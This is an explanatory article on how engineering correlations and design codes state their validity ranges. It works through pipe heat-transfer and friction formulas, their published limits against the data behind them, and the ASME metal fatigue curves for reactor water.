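# Stated validity ranges of engineering correlations and design codes

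## What correlations, design codes and validity ranges are

In engineering, a correlation is a formula whose form or constants come at least partly from test data. Engineers use correlations to predict, for example, how much pressure a pump must supply to push water through a pipe, or how much load a concrete beam will carry. A design code is a published set of rules for designing a class of structures or equipment, and many of its rules are correlations with a safety factor attached. Good practice is to publish each formula with a stated validity range, which gives the input limits within which the formula is claimed to be reliable.

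These formulas are called "correlations" for historical reasons. In their 2019 draft report *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explain that such formulas correlate an event with other variables in the flow. In their case, the event is the point at which boiling water stops cooling nuclear fuel well. Statisticians use the word more narrowly, for the degree to which two quantities rise and fall together.

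### Why engineers fit formulas

Theory often supplies the right equations but not an answer that a designer can use. The Navier-Stokes equations, which are roughly Newton's second law applied to a small parcel of fluid, describe the flow in a pipe or over a wing, but computing every eddy of a turbulent flow takes far too much computation for routine design. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the equations can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a contrived case (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). The proof settled a famous problem in mathematics, but specialists interviewed by Kovac in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* said it changed little for engineers. Justin Beroz, who runs a turbulence company, said of designing for drag and lift that "it's always done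 experimentally". A new airplane can take a decade and $30 billion, and Beroz estimates that roughly half of both goes to physical prototypes and wind tunnels. Florian Schaefer of New York University added that the equations are themselves an approximation with a "regime of validity".

*Lecture 17 CM3110 Heat Transfer*, a set of teaching slides by Morrison (2020), describes the usual route from theory to correlation. The engineer solves an idealized version of the problem, uses it to identify the governing equations of the real one, and rewrites those equations in dimensionless form to show which combinations of variables matter. Experiments then test the result. If they show that something is missing, such as a length describing surface roughness, the engineer revises the model and runs more experiments until they yield a useful correlation.

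### Dimensionless groups

A dimensionless group is a combination of variables in which all the units cancel. The best known is the Reynolds number,

Re = D·U/ν,

where D is the pipe's diameter, U the average speed of the fluid and ν its kinematic viscosity (its resistance to shearing divided by its density). It compares the fluid's inertia with the viscous forces that damp out disturbances.

The pressure lost per metre of smooth pipe depends on the diameter D, speed U, density and viscosity. Testing every combination of ten values of each would take 10,000 tests. Dimensional analysis shows that in a long smooth pipe the friction factor, f = (pressure loss per metre)·D/(½·density·U²), depends only on the Reynolds number, so ten or twenty tests can trace the whole curve.

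This is why engineers can use a test on a small pipe to predict the pressure loss in a large one. Water at room temperature has a kinematic viscosity of about one millionth of a square metre per second, so water moving at 2 metres per second through a 5-centimetre laboratory pipe has a Reynolds number of 100,000. A light oil with ten times that viscosity, moving at 1 metre per second through a pipe a metre wide, has the same Reynolds number. Both pipes have a friction factor of about 0.018. The pressure losses are roughly 720 pascals per metre in the laboratory pipe and 8 in the oil pipe, but an engineer can calculate the second from the first with simple arithmetic.

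The substitution works only if every group that matters is the same in both pipes. If the large pipe is rough, the ratio of roughness to diameter matters too, and a test on smooth pipe does not measure its effect. The flow in both pipes must also be in the same regime, a range of conditions in which one physical mechanism governs. Below a Reynolds number of about 2,000, the fluid in a pipe moves in orderly layers, and the friction factor falls in proportion to 1/Re. In turbulent flow it falls much more slowly, so a curve fitted in one regime does not apply in the other.

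When a correlation is written in dimensionless groups, its validity range limits the values of those groups rather than individual quantities such as pipe diameter. Michigan Tech published a friction formula with the advice not to use it above a Reynolds number of one million, the upper limit of the older equation it follows in turbulent flow. This limit is not tied to a particular diameter or fluid, so fast-moving water in a narrow pipe can exceed it while slow-moving oil in a wide pipe stays within it.

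### What codes and stated ranges commit anyone to

A typical code rule starts from a correlation for strength, reduces the predicted strength by some factor, and requires the expected load to stay below the reduced value. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) describes standards in its *Standards & Certification FAQ* as technical definitions and guidelines written by committees of experts, and notes elsewhere that people often use "code" and "standard" interchangeably. ASME cannot compel anyone to follow its standards, but they become binding when a contract requires them or a government writes them into regulation. Building codes are written in mandatory language, but they too have the force of law only where a local authority has adopted them, according to PHCPPros' *The Difference Between Building Codes and Industry Standards*.

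A design code's rules are legally binding as printed. If the committee printed no validity range for a rule, a designer can comply fully with the code while working far outside the conditions tested to develop that rule.

A stated range, where there is one, usually gives a minimum and a maximum for each input, such as pressure or flow. Two other regions matter as much. The covered region is the part of the input space that the test data fill, and it is often much smaller than the stated range. The expected domain is the set of conditions in which people will use the formula. A sound correlation has its expected domain inside its covered region. Checking this requires the test data, because the printed limits alone do not show which conditions the data cover.

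Kaizer and colleagues treat the reactor formulas as data-driven because their coefficients come from experiments, even though physics may suggest the mathematical form. In their view, engineers must check such a formula against measurements and should not use it outside the range of those measurements. The measurements used to find a formula's error are its validation data. Ideally, they are separate from the data used to fit the formula, because a formula will look more accurate on the points it was fitted to than on new ones. Relying on the whole of a stated range also assumes that the formula predicts about equally well throughout it, and Kaizer (2015) found that the usual checks can fail to test this assumption.

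NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) makes a related distinction between a model's "domain of validation" and its "limits". The domain of validation is the region of inputs for which the model's results compare well with measurements or another accepted reference. The limits are the broadest bounds within which the model produces results at all. A model runs normally on inputs that are outside the domain of validation but within the limits, but nobody has checked its output there. A simple formula in a spreadsheet returns a result for practically any input, however far outside its domain of validation.

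### Scatter, margin and extrapolation error

People often conflate three things that can separate a prediction from the truth or from a safe design.

Scatter is the variation among results inside the tested conditions. Penn State's course notes *SLR Estimation & Prediction* fit a straight line to skin cancer deaths against latitude in 49 US states. At 40 degrees north, the line predicts 150 deaths per 10 million people. The 95% prediction interval, which should contain a single new observation 95 times in 100, runs from 111 to 189. More data would give a more precise estimate of the average line, but places at the same latitude would still differ. Nominally identical bolts or beams vary in the same way. NASA uses the term aleatory uncertainty for the part of this variation that is inherent in the physical system, which further study cannot remove.

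Margin is the deliberate gap between the predicted limit and what a design is allowed to reach. Suppose tests on a type of bolt give strengths between 90 and 110 kilonewtons where the formula predicts 100. A code might then allow a load of 60, which covers the weakest bolt tested and leaves room for poor workmanship or a load larger than planned. "Conservative" means erring on the safe side, so a conservative formula underpredicts strength or overpredicts damage.

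Extrapolation error comes from using an equation outside the conditions in which it was tested. Penn State's *Extrapolation* defines extrapolation as using a fitted equation for inputs outside the range of the data behind it, and calls it dangerous in general. When there are several inputs, the definition should also cover any combination of them that the test data do not surround. OpenStax's *Predictions and Prediction Intervals* gives the example of a line fitted to the heights of boys aged 3 to 10. The line fits well, but using it to predict the height of a 25-year-old man would be a mistake, because nothing in the data shows that growth continues at the same rate.

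Engineers usually size a formula's margin by looking at the scatter in its validation data. The errors in those data are a sample of all the errors the formula would make in use, and Kaizer and colleagues identify a key assumption that this sample is representative. The assumption is reasonable inside the region the data cover, but outside it there is no sample. A generous margin may still be large enough there, but nobody had evidence for that when they chose it.

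### A straight line fitted to a curve

A small calculation shows how much scatter and extrapolation error can differ. Suppose the true relation is y = x², and an engineer who does not know this measures y without error at x = 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. The best-fitting straight line is y = 4x − 3.5, which is within 0.5 of every measurement.

The standard error of a prediction at a new point x is

s·√(1 + 1/n + (x − mean)²/Sxx).

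Here s is the typical distance of the data from the line, calculated by dividing the sum of the squared residuals by n − 2 and taking the square root. The number of data points is n, the mean is the average of their x values, and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of those x values from the mean. The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of a single new observation, 1/n for uncertainty in the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty in its slope, which matters more the farther x is from the mean.

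In this case s = 0.54, n = 5, the mean is 2 and Sxx = 2.5. At x = 6 the root is √(1 + 0.2 + 6.4) = 2.76, so the standard error is 1.49. Student's t value for 95% and n − 2 = 3 degrees of freedom is 3.18, which gives an interval of ±4.7.

| x | Truth | Line | Truth minus line | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | ±2.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 | ±1.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.5 | ±2.2 |
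| 4 | 16 | 12.5 | 3.5 | ±2.9 |
| 6 | 36 | 20.5 | 15.5 | ±4.7 |

The interval widens outside the data, but this accounts for only one risk of extrapolation, that the engineer may have the wrong slope. The derivation assumes that the true relation is a straight line, and here it is not. The line's true error is (x − 2)² − 0.5, which grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data, while the interval grows at most in proportion to that distance. The true value falls outside the interval from about x = 3.8, not far past the last measurement. Penn State's conditions for using the formula are therefore that x lies within the range of the data and that the relation is linear, with errors that are independent, normally distributed and equally spread.

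More tests of the same kind make the interval at x = 6 more misleading. With 500 measurements spread evenly between 1 and 3, the interval shrinks to about ±0.6, but the error is still 15.7.

A safety margin that is large enough over one range can be too small outside it. If y is a load that a part must bear, adding 2.2 to every prediction is safe for all x between 1 and 3, but at x = 6 the result is still 13.3 too low.

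Plotting the misses, which is standard practice, reveals the bend in this example because the data have no noise: the truth lies above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. With ordinary experimental scatter of one or two units, five points would not reveal the bend. Real formulas based on far better data have the same problem. McKeon, Zagarola and Smits (2005), in *A new friction factor relationship for fully developed pipe flow*, found that the constants in a friction law known as "universal" were accurate over only a limited range of Reynolds numbers and unsuitable for extrapolation.

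### How a range can fail

The most obvious failure is to use a correlation or code outside its stated limits. Electronics Cooling's *Thermal Facts and Fairytales* describes an analysis of cooling by free convection, in which warm fluid rises and carries heat away, around an object of very small diameter. The Rayleigh number, which measures how strongly buoyancy drives the flow, was at least a hundred times lower than in any of the data behind the correlation. The calculated heat transfer coefficient was above 5,000 watts per square metre per degree. Textbooks give about 2 to 25 for free convection in gases and up to about 1,000 in liquids, so an experienced reader could see that something was wrong. Often the wrong answer looks ordinary, and the only protection is to compare the inputs with the limits and act on the result. This did not happen effectively when engineers assessed the foam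 strike on the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

A design can also be within every limit and still fall in a part of the range that nobody has tested. Regulators of reactor fuel have had to consider this possibility.

Checking a formula's stated limits does not reveal whether the formula lacks a relevant variable. If every pipe in the test series was smooth, the data could not show that roughness matters, and the published range will not include it. An engineer with a rusty pipe can then find every listed input within bounds. The same can happen with size when laboratories test small specimens because large ones are expensive, and builders then use the formula for large ones.

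A formula may also leave out a mechanism. A short steel rod 10 millimetres thick starts to crush at a load of about 20 kilonewtons, and a correlation from tests on short rods will predict this well. A rod of the same steel and thickness, but a metre long and free to pivot at its ends, bows sideways and fails at about 1 kilonewton. Length is a missing variable here too, but adding a length term to the crushing formula would be the wrong fix, because the long rod buckles instead of crushing. The designer needs a separate check for buckling. The crushing formula still predicts crushing correctly, and its stated range can be accurate. At the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, the design checks on new steam generators covered tube vibration in one direction, but the tubes vibrated in another direction and wore out.

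## Heat transfer and friction formulas for pipes and their published ranges

Flow through a straight round pipe is one of the most thoroughly measured flows in engineering. Designers of boilers, car radiators and pipelines need to predict how quickly heat passes between the wall and the fluid, and how much pressure the fluid loses to friction. The standard formulas for both are correlations, which handbooks usually print with a validity range. These ranges often differ between books, and some extend well beyond the measurements.

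### The Dittus-Boelter equation

The best-known formula for heat transfer in turbulent pipe flow is the Dittus-Boelter equation. When the wall heats the fluid, it reads

Nu = 0.023 Re^0.8 Pr^0.4.

Re is the Reynolds number. Nu, the Nusselt number, equals hD/k, where h is the heat transfer coefficient, D is the pipe's diameter and k is the fluid's thermal conductivity. The coefficient h is the number of watts that pass through each square metre of wall for each degree of temperature difference between the wall and the fluid. A Nusselt number of 100 means that the flow carries heat 100 times as fast as conduction would through a still layer of the fluid one diameter thick.

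The Prandtl number, Pr, is the fluid's kinematic viscosity divided by its thermal diffusivity (a measure of how fast temperature differences even out). It is about 0.7 for air, 6 for water at 27 °C, and in the hundreds for many oils. The exponent of Pr is 0.4 when the wall heats the fluid and 0.3 when the wall cools it.

*Source code for ht.conv_internal* (Bell, 2016), part of an open-source library for engineers, gives the usual limits as a Reynolds number of at least 10,000, a Prandtl number between 0.6 and 160, and a pipe at least 10 diameters long. Below the Reynolds limit, the flow may not be fully turbulent. The Prandtl limits exclude liquid metals and very thick oils. The pipe has a minimum length because heat transfer is higher near the entrance, before the flow has settled.

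### Where the equation came from

The equation Dittus and Boelter published in 1930, in their work on car radiators, had different constants from the modern version. Bell gives the original coefficients as 0.0243 for heating and 0.0265 for cooling. In 1998 R.H.S. Winterton argued that the modern version probably came from another engineer, McAdams. Williams (2011), in *If the Dittus and Boelter equation is really the McAdams equation*, found conclusive evidence for this. McAdams had credited Dittus and Boelter with taking the fluid's properties at its average temperature, which may be why the equation carries their names.

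Williams also found that 0.023 came from a friction formula. The formula for smooth tubes that engineers attribute to McAdams was the work of a graduate student, E.C. Koo. With the friction factor f defined as in the previous section, it is f = 0.184 Re^−0.2. The Reynolds analogy supplies the other half of the derivation. It holds that the same eddies carry both momentum and heat to the wall, so that for a fluid with a Prandtl number of 1,

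Nu/(Re·Pr) = f/8 = 0.023 Re^−0.2.

Multiplying by Re gives Nu = 0.023 Re^0.8. The power of Pr then adjusts the result for other fluids.

An engineer therefore cannot find out which tests support the coefficient from the paper that textbooks cite. The Sieder-Tate equation, a closely related formula that corrects for viscosity at the wall, has a similar problem. Bell notes that it does not appear in the 1936 paper usually cited for it, and that some books print its coefficient as 0.023 instead of 0.027. Nobody seems to know why, and the choice changes the result by 17%.

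### Published ranges and the data behind them

*Heat transfer coefficients of laminar, transitional, quasi-turbulent and turbulent flow* (Meyer, Everts and colleagues, 2019) collects the published ranges of six standard equations and the tests behind them. These ranges often differ from those in Bell's library, most of which come from a standard handbook.

| Equation | Range in Meyer and colleagues | Range in Bell |
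|---|---|---|
| Dittus-Boelter | Re 3,000 to 1 million, Pr 0.7 to 120 | Re from 10,000, Pr 0.6 to 160 |
| Colburn | Re from 10,000, Pr 0.7 to 160 | Re 10,000 to 100,000, Pr 0.5 to 3 |
| Hausen | Re 2,300 to 1 million, Pr 0.6 to 1,000 | Re 10,000 to 5 million, Pr 0.7 to 3 |
| Gnielinski | Re 2,300 to 1 million, Pr 0.6 to 100,000 | Re 2,300 to 5 million, Pr 0.5 to 2,000 |

Colburn's equation is the Dittus-Boelter equation with the Prandtl number raised to the power of one third. It has two published ranges, and water at 27 °C is well inside one and outside the other.

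Meyer and colleagues could readily obtain two of the older data sets used for the Dittus-Boelter equation. The highest Reynolds number in either set is 51,059, about a twentieth of the equation's published upper limit of one million. The lowest Prandtl number is 2.9, for warm water, but the published range extends down to 0.7, for gases. Meyer and colleagues could not confirm some of the other sources, so the original evidence may have been somewhat broader.

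The data also leave part of the range empty, where the Prandtl and Reynolds numbers are both high. For example, cooling an oil with a Prandtl number of 100 at a Reynolds number of 200,000 is within both published ranges. But no cooled oil in the data went above a Reynolds number of 45,265, and the thickest one, with Prandtl numbers of 62 to 229, stopped at 9,363. This is because pushing a viscous liquid through a tube fast enough to make it strongly turbulent takes a great deal of pressure. Many of the tests at high Prandtl numbers were not in turbulent flow at all.

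In all the data Meyer and colleagues found for the six equations, the highest Reynolds number was 401,600 and the highest Prandtl number in turbulent flow was 276. Yet the published ranges go up to a Reynolds number of 5 million for an equation by Petukhov and a Prandtl number of 100,000 for Gnielinski's. Meyer and colleagues concluded that these limits came from extrapolation.

They then made 1,180 measurements of their own, with water and with water containing carbon nanotubes. The tubes were 4 to 19 millimetres wide, the Reynolds numbers ran from 2,445 to 220,818, and the Prandtl numbers from 3 to 10. The Dittus-Boelter equation had an average error of 14% and came within 20% of the measurement for 76% of the points, compared with 8% and 92% for Gnielinski's equation.

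Meyer and colleagues fitted a new formula to these measurements, with an average error of 4.4%. On 1,147 points from other laboratories, covering Prandtl numbers from 0.47 to 276, its average error was 15%. Gnielinski's equation has the same average error on those points, even though Gnielinski used many of them to develop it, so much of the error is probably due to scatter in the old measurements rather than a failure of extrapolation. The share due to scatter is unknown because journals did not require an uncertainty analysis when most of the early experiments took place.

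Comparing the formulas gives some idea of where they are reliable. The older equations agree with the new one to within 20% for Reynolds numbers between 10,000 and 47,000, but differ from it by up to 60% outside that range. The upper limit of the range is close to the highest Reynolds numbers in the old data for the Dittus-Boelter equation.

### Gnielinski's equation

In 1976 Gnielinski published an equation that many engineers now prefer. In its basic form, for a long pipe whose wall is not much hotter or colder than the fluid, it is

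Nu = (f/8)(Re − 1000)Pr / [1 + 12.7·√(f/8)·(Pr^(2/3) − 1)].

For a smooth pipe, the friction factor f in Gnielinski's equation can come from Petukhov's formula, f = (0.79 ln Re − 1.64)^−2. Most of the equation's structure also comes from Petukhov, who derived it by analyzing turbulent flow. Gnielinski's equation subtracts 1,000 from the Reynolds number, which makes the predicted heat transfer fall faster as the flow nears the laminar transition. Its predictions were within 20% of nearly 90% of about 800 published measurements.

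The table gives the Nusselt numbers for water with a Prandtl number of 6.

| Re | Dittus-Boelter | Gnielinski | Long pipe, laminar flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 270 | 308 | – |
| 3,000 | 28 | 21 | – |
| 2,000 | 21 | 12 | 3.66 to 4.36 |

At a Reynolds number of 50,000, the equations differ by 14%, and the newer one is not clearly right. The formula that Meyer and colleagues fitted gives about 270.

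At a Reynolds number of 3,000, the Dittus-Boelter equation gives a Nusselt number a third higher than Gnielinski's equation does. The Meyer formula gives about 22, which supports Gnielinski's result. Bell's range for the Dittus-Boelter equation excludes this Reynolds number, but the wider range starts at 3,000. For Reynolds numbers between 2,300 and 4,000, Gnielinski later recommended interpolating linearly from the laminar value to the value his equation gives at 4,000. For a long heated pipe, this gives about 15 at 3,000, more than a quarter below what his equation gives directly.

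At a Reynolds number of 2,000, the flow is normally laminar. Once the flow is fully developed, theory gives a Nusselt number of 3.66 for a wall at constant temperature and 4.36 for a wall that supplies heat at a constant rate. The Dittus-Boelter equation gives 21 for water, about five times the laminar value. In a tube 2 centimetres wide whose wall gives off 2,000 watts per square metre, the equation predicts that the wall will be about 3 degrees hotter than the water. The laminar value implies about 15 degrees, provided that buoyancy does not stir the water. The equation therefore underestimates the wall temperature, which is unsafe when the water is needed to keep the wall cool.

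The error is smaller in a short tube because heat transfer is higher before the temperature profile has fully developed, which takes roughly 600 diameters at this Reynolds number. For a tube 100 diameters long, Hausen's laminar formula gives an average Nusselt number of 7.7, and the Dittus-Boelter result is still nearly three times that value.

Gnielinski's equation is also wrong here, by a factor of about three, but a Reynolds number of 2,000 is below the limit stated for it in both sources. Below 1,000 it gives a negative Nusselt number, which would mean heat flowing from cold to hot. That error is easy to notice, but a Nusselt number of 21 looks ordinary.

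Engineering software may give no warning either. Bell lists the limits in the notes to each function, but the functions do not check them. The Dittus-Boelter function cannot check the length limit because it does not take the pipe's length as an input. For a laminar formula by Sieder and Tate, Bell warns of "very false results" outside the boundaries and advises a Reynolds number below 10,000, but the worked example directly below the warning uses 100,000.

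### Using the formulas to check simulations

Researchers still test new computer models against the old equations. *Topology optimization of two-fluid turbulent heat exchangers* (2026) compares a simulation with the Dittus-Boelter and Blasius formulas for a smooth pipe at five Reynolds numbers, and treats the agreement as confirmation that the simulation is valid. This check can catch a gross mistake, but it cannot show that the simulation is accurate to a few percent, because the Dittus-Boelter equation was off by 14% on average in the Pretoria measurements.

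*Direct numerical simulation of turbulent heat transfer in water* (2026) tests the formulas against simulations that compute the turbulent motion directly, in water whose viscosity and conductivity vary with temperature. Over twelve cases, Petukhov's method gave heat transfer between 18% too low and 25% too high, and the Sieder-Tate equation between 1% and 24% too high. Both methods correct for the difference between the fluid near the wall and the fluid in the middle of the pipe. The Dittus-Boelter equation adjusts only for whether the fluid is being heated or cooled, so a large temperature difference can make it inaccurate even when Re, Pr and pipe length are all within range.

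There is a reasonable case for extrapolating some formulas further than others. In *Heat Transfer Correlations for Intube Turbulent Flow of Liquids and Gases*, a review for the industrial research company HTRI, which revised it in 1981, Ganguli (1964) found an equation of the Dittus-Boelter type adequate for most designs. He or she recommended one of Petukhov's type for general use, however, because its form owes more to theory and engineers can extend it to extreme conditions "with more confidence". A formula with the right structure should lose accuracy more slowly as it is extrapolated. Friction in smooth pipes is a good test of this, because the standard law has a theoretical form and later experiments went far beyond the data used to set its constants.

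### Friction in smooth and rough pipes

In 1913 Blasius fitted a simple power law to measurements of friction in smooth pipes:

f = 0.3164/Re^0.25.

Meyer and colleagues list the formula's range as Reynolds numbers from 4,000 to 100,000. All their measurements, including some at twice the upper limit, were within 5% of the formula's predictions, with an average error of 1.4%.

Prandtl's law for smooth pipes rests on a theory of how the flow speed varies across the pipe. The theory holds that, over much of the pipe, speed increases with the logarithm of the distance from the wall. Averaging the speed over the pipe leads to

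1/√f = 2.0 log(Re·√f) − 0.8,

where the logarithm is to base 10. Because f appears on both sides, the engineer guesses a value, calculates a new one and repeats. At a Reynolds number of 100,000, a first guess of 0.02 leads to 0.0178 and then to 0.0180, where it settles. Theory supplies the logarithm, but Prandtl took the constants 2.0 and 0.8 from a fit to Nikuradse's 1932 experiments, at Reynolds numbers from 3,100 to 3.2 million.

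Colebrook's 1939 equation adds roughness:

1/√f = −2 log[(ε/D)/3.7 + 2.51/(Re·√f)].

Here ε is a length that represents the height of the bumps on the wall. If ε is zero, the equation reduces to Prandtl's law. At very high Reynolds numbers, the term containing the Reynolds number becomes negligible, and friction depends only on the relative roughness ε/D. The Moody diagram, a chart engineers have long used to look up friction factors, plots this equation.

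At a Reynolds number of 10 million, which is far outside its range, Blasius's law gives a friction factor of 0.0056, while Prandtl's gives 0.0081. A designer who used Blasius's formula would therefore underestimate the pressure loss by about 30%. For a steel pipe a metre wide with a typical roughness of 0.045 millimetres, Colebrook's equation gives 0.0107.

Colebrook's equation is itself an approximation for some surfaces, because it includes the height of the roughness but not the type of surface. In *Roughness effects in turbulent pipe flow*, Shockling, Allen and Smits measured friction in a pipe with a honed finish, common in machinery, with bumps 1/17,000 of the pipe's diameter. They found that as the flow went from smooth to rough behaviour, the friction factor followed a curve with a bend, like the one Nikuradse had found in pipes coated with sand, rather than Colebrook's steadily falling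 curve. They advised caution in using the Moody diagram for this transition.

### The Princeton Superpipe

Many industrial pipes run at Reynolds numbers above those Nikuradse reached. According to Princeton University's *SuperPipe Facility* page, earlier experiments were hard to reconcile and few covered this range. The university built the Superpipe to supply the missing data.

Such Reynolds numbers are hard to reach in a laboratory. In a pipe 10 centimetres wide, ordinary air would need to move at about 15 times the speed of sound to reach 35 million. Compressing the air lowers its kinematic viscosity, because it becomes denser while its resistance to shearing barely changes. Zagarola, Smits and colleagues used air at up to 220 atmospheres in *Experiments in high reynolds number turbulent pipe flow*, and at that pressure a few tens of metres per second is enough. The facility covered Reynolds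 numbers from about 31,000 to 35 million, and the upper limit was ten times the previous maximum.

Zagarola and Smits (1998), in *Mean-flow scaling of turbulent pipe flow*, reported friction more than 5% above Prandtl's law at high Reynolds numbers. McKeon and colleagues later repeated the measurements with a thinner probe and better corrections for errors in pressure readings. The revised results stayed within 1.4% of Prandtl's law up to a Reynolds number of 410,000, but differed from it by 2% at 1.8 million and 3% at 4 million. The deviation at 1.8 million falls inside the range of Nikuradse's data, where Prandtl had fitted the constants.

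McKeon and colleagues also had a useful way to find the range of their own replacement formula. They fitted it again and again to different parts of the data. If the formula has the right form, its constants should come out the same each time. They did so only between Reynolds numbers of 310,000 and 18 million, once the team had set aside one outlying point. Within those limits the formula

1/√f = 1.930 log(Re·√f) − 0.537

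matched the remaining data to within 0.5%. McKeon and colleagues had measurements up to 35 million but left the highest ones out of the fit. They suspected that one of their pressure corrections, which was itself an extrapolation, was wrong there. The published range is therefore narrower than the range of the experiment, the reverse of what happened with the heat transfer formulas.

### Disagreement at high Reynolds numbers

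Another laboratory then found a deviation in the opposite direction. In *Friction factor for high Reynolds number*, Furuichi and Terao (2013) used a large water-flow facility at AIST, a Japanese national research institute, to reach a Reynolds number of 17.7 million. Above 100,000, their friction factors were lower than Prandtl's. *High Reynolds number examination for fully developed pipe flow*, a later paper by Furuichi, Wada and colleagues, reports a 6% difference between results from the same facility and those from the Superpipe at a Reynolds number of 10 million. Prandtl's law is roughly midway between the two sets of results. Each team had a formula that fitted its own data to within about 1%, so the quality of fit could not be used to determine which experiment was wrong.

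Simulations support the Japanese results, though only at lower Reynolds numbers. *Direct numerical simulations of turbulent pipe flow* (Yao, Rezaeiravesh and colleagues, 2023) reports friction slightly above Prandtl's law at the low end of its range and below it at the high end, in good agreement with Furuichi's experiments. *One-point statistics for turbulent pipe flow up to Reτ≈6000* (Pirozzoli, Romero and colleagues, 2021) also reports systematic deviations from the law. Its largest simulation was at a Reynolds number of about 280,000 as defined here, so it provides little direct evidence about flow at 10 million.

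Researchers have offered different explanations for the Superpipe's higher friction. *A possible reinterpretation of the Princeton superpipe data* argues that the pipe was effectively rough at the higher Reynolds numbers and followed Colebrook's equation. McKeon and colleagues thought this unlikely below a Reynolds number of about 27 million. Furuichi's *International collaborative research work for friction factor and universal velocity profile* reports on a project with Germany's national measurement institute that ended in 2024. The Japanese and German friction measurements agreed very closely, and the researchers traced the Superpipe's different value to the shape of the velocity profile in the central part of the flow.

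Agreement between two national measurement laboratories is strong evidence, and together with the simulations it makes the lower friction values more likely. Researchers still disagree about pipe turbulence more broadly. *High Reynolds number trends of centerline mean velocity and normal stress* (2025), which describes experiments at the large CICLoPE pipe in Italy, notes that measurements at the centre of the pipe from different facilities "are far from agreeing".

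An error of a few percent in the friction of a smooth pipe matters little to most designers. Roughness alone adds about 30% in the steel pipe described above. Meyer and colleagues, whose data stopped at a Reynolds number of about 220,000, judged the existing friction formulas so accurate that further research was unnecessary. That was a fair conclusion for the conditions they tested. The theoretical form of Prandtl's law also kept the error to a few percent, as Ganguli hoped such a form would, up to a Reynolds number of 35 million, about ten times the highest in the data used to set its constants. At 35 million, Blasius's power law, whose range ends at 100,000, would have been about 40% too low.

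Newer fitting methods face the same limits in the data. *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) fits Nikuradse's rough-pipe measurements using symbolic regression, in which a computer searches for both a formula and its constants. The new formula lowered the average error from 3.55% to 2.88%. *Order of Magnitude Analysis and Data-Based Physics-Informed Symbolic Regression* (2026) applies the same kind of search to Nikuradse's and the Superpipe's data combined. If the Superpipe's friction measurements are 6% too high at a Reynolds number of 10 million, a formula that fits them perfectly will also be 6% too high there.

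## Metal fatigue curves and the effect of reactor water

Fatigue is the cracking of metal under repeated loads, which can be far smaller than the load that would break the part in a single pull. Small cracks start, usually at the surface, and grow a little with each cycle. The ASME code's fatigue curves for nuclear plants came from specimens tested in air, but many of the parts designed with them operate in hot water.

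### Curves of stress against cycles

Laboratories measure fatigue life by repeatedly stretching and compressing a specimen between fixed limits until it cracks, then testing new specimens at other limits. An S-N curve plots the size of the cycle against the number of cycles survived. In the traditional picture, the curve eventually flattens at an endurance limit, a stress that the metal can bear any number of times.

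Reactor components go through far fewer stress cycles than aircraft or rotating machines, and most of these cycles occur when the plant heats up, cools down or changes pressure. *Effect of LWR Coolant Environments on the Fatigue Life of Reactor Materials*, which Argonne National Laboratory prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2007, puts the number at typically less than a few thousand over the design life. These cycles can be large enough to deform the metal permanently, so laboratories control the strain in fatigue tests. Strain is the change in length as a percentage of the original length, and the strain amplitude is half the difference between the highest and lowest strain in a cycle.

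The usual formula for the average life N is

ln N = A − B ln(ε − C),

where ε is the strain amplitude in percent and A, B and C are constants fitted to tests. C is the endurance limit, and the predicted life becomes infinite as ε falls towards it. ASME's original constants for stainless steel were A = 6.954, B = 2.0 and C = 0.167, which give an average life of about 19,300 cycles at an amplitude of 0.4%.

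Most early tests ran until the specimen broke, but later tests usually stop when the peak tensile stress has dropped by 25%, which corresponds to a crack about 3 millimetres deep.

### The factors of 2 and 20

ASME developed the curves from tests on small polished specimens in air at room temperature. It fitted a curve to the average life and lowered it to allow for mean stress, a steady tension added to the cyclic stress, such as welding can leave behind. It then divided the stress by 2 and, separately, the number of cycles by 20. At each point, the design curve uses whichever result gives the shorter life.

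The table works this out for stainless steel with the original constants, leaving out the adjustment for mean stress.

| Strain amplitude | Average life (cycles) | Average life divided by 20 | Average life at twice the strain | Design life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 2,600 | 130 | 510 | 130 |
| 0.4% | 19,300 | 960 | 2,600 | 960 |
| 0.2% | 960,000 | 48,000 | 19,300 | 19,300 |

The factor of 20 controls the design when the stress cycles are large. When they are small, the factor of 2 controls, because the curve is nearly flat and a slight error in stress greatly changes the life.

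According to the NRC report, the two factors convert results for small polished specimens into estimates for real components and are not safety margins. Cooper, an engineer commenting on the original intent of the rules, described the factor of 20 as the product of 2.0 for scatter in the data, 2.5 for size, and 4.0 for "surface finish, atmosphere, etc." A large, rough component made from a weak batch of steel could use up most of the 20 even without any effect from the water.

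The word "atmosphere" caused confusion. ASME's document explaining the rules listed environment among the effects the factors were meant to cover. According to Cooper, however, "atmosphere" meant the air of an industrial site as opposed to an air-conditioned laboratory, and did not include reactor coolant. A separate paragraph of the code warned that the tests had not included corrosive environments that might speed up fatigue, and told designers to allow for them. The code therefore stated a limit on its curves, but it gave no method for working beyond it and provided the same curves for wet and dry parts.

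The original stainless steel curve also overestimated fatigue life in air. A fit to a larger set of tests gives A = 6.891, B = 1.920 and C = 0.112. At a strain amplitude of 0.2%, this fit lowers the estimated average life from 960,000 cycles to about 105,000. The design life in the table is 19,300 cycles, so the average life was about 5 times the design life instead of 50 times. ASME adopted a corrected curve in 2009.

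### Tests in hot water

By the early 1990s, Higuchi and Iida in Japan and Argonne in the United States had found that reactor water could shorten fatigue life considerably. *Effect of LWR Water Environments on the Fatigue Life of Reactor Materials* (Chopra and Stevens, 2018) puts the reduction under certain conditions at a factor of about 12 for stainless steels, 3 for nickel alloys, and 17 for carbon and low-alloy steels. For carbon steel, that is nearly the entire factor of 20.

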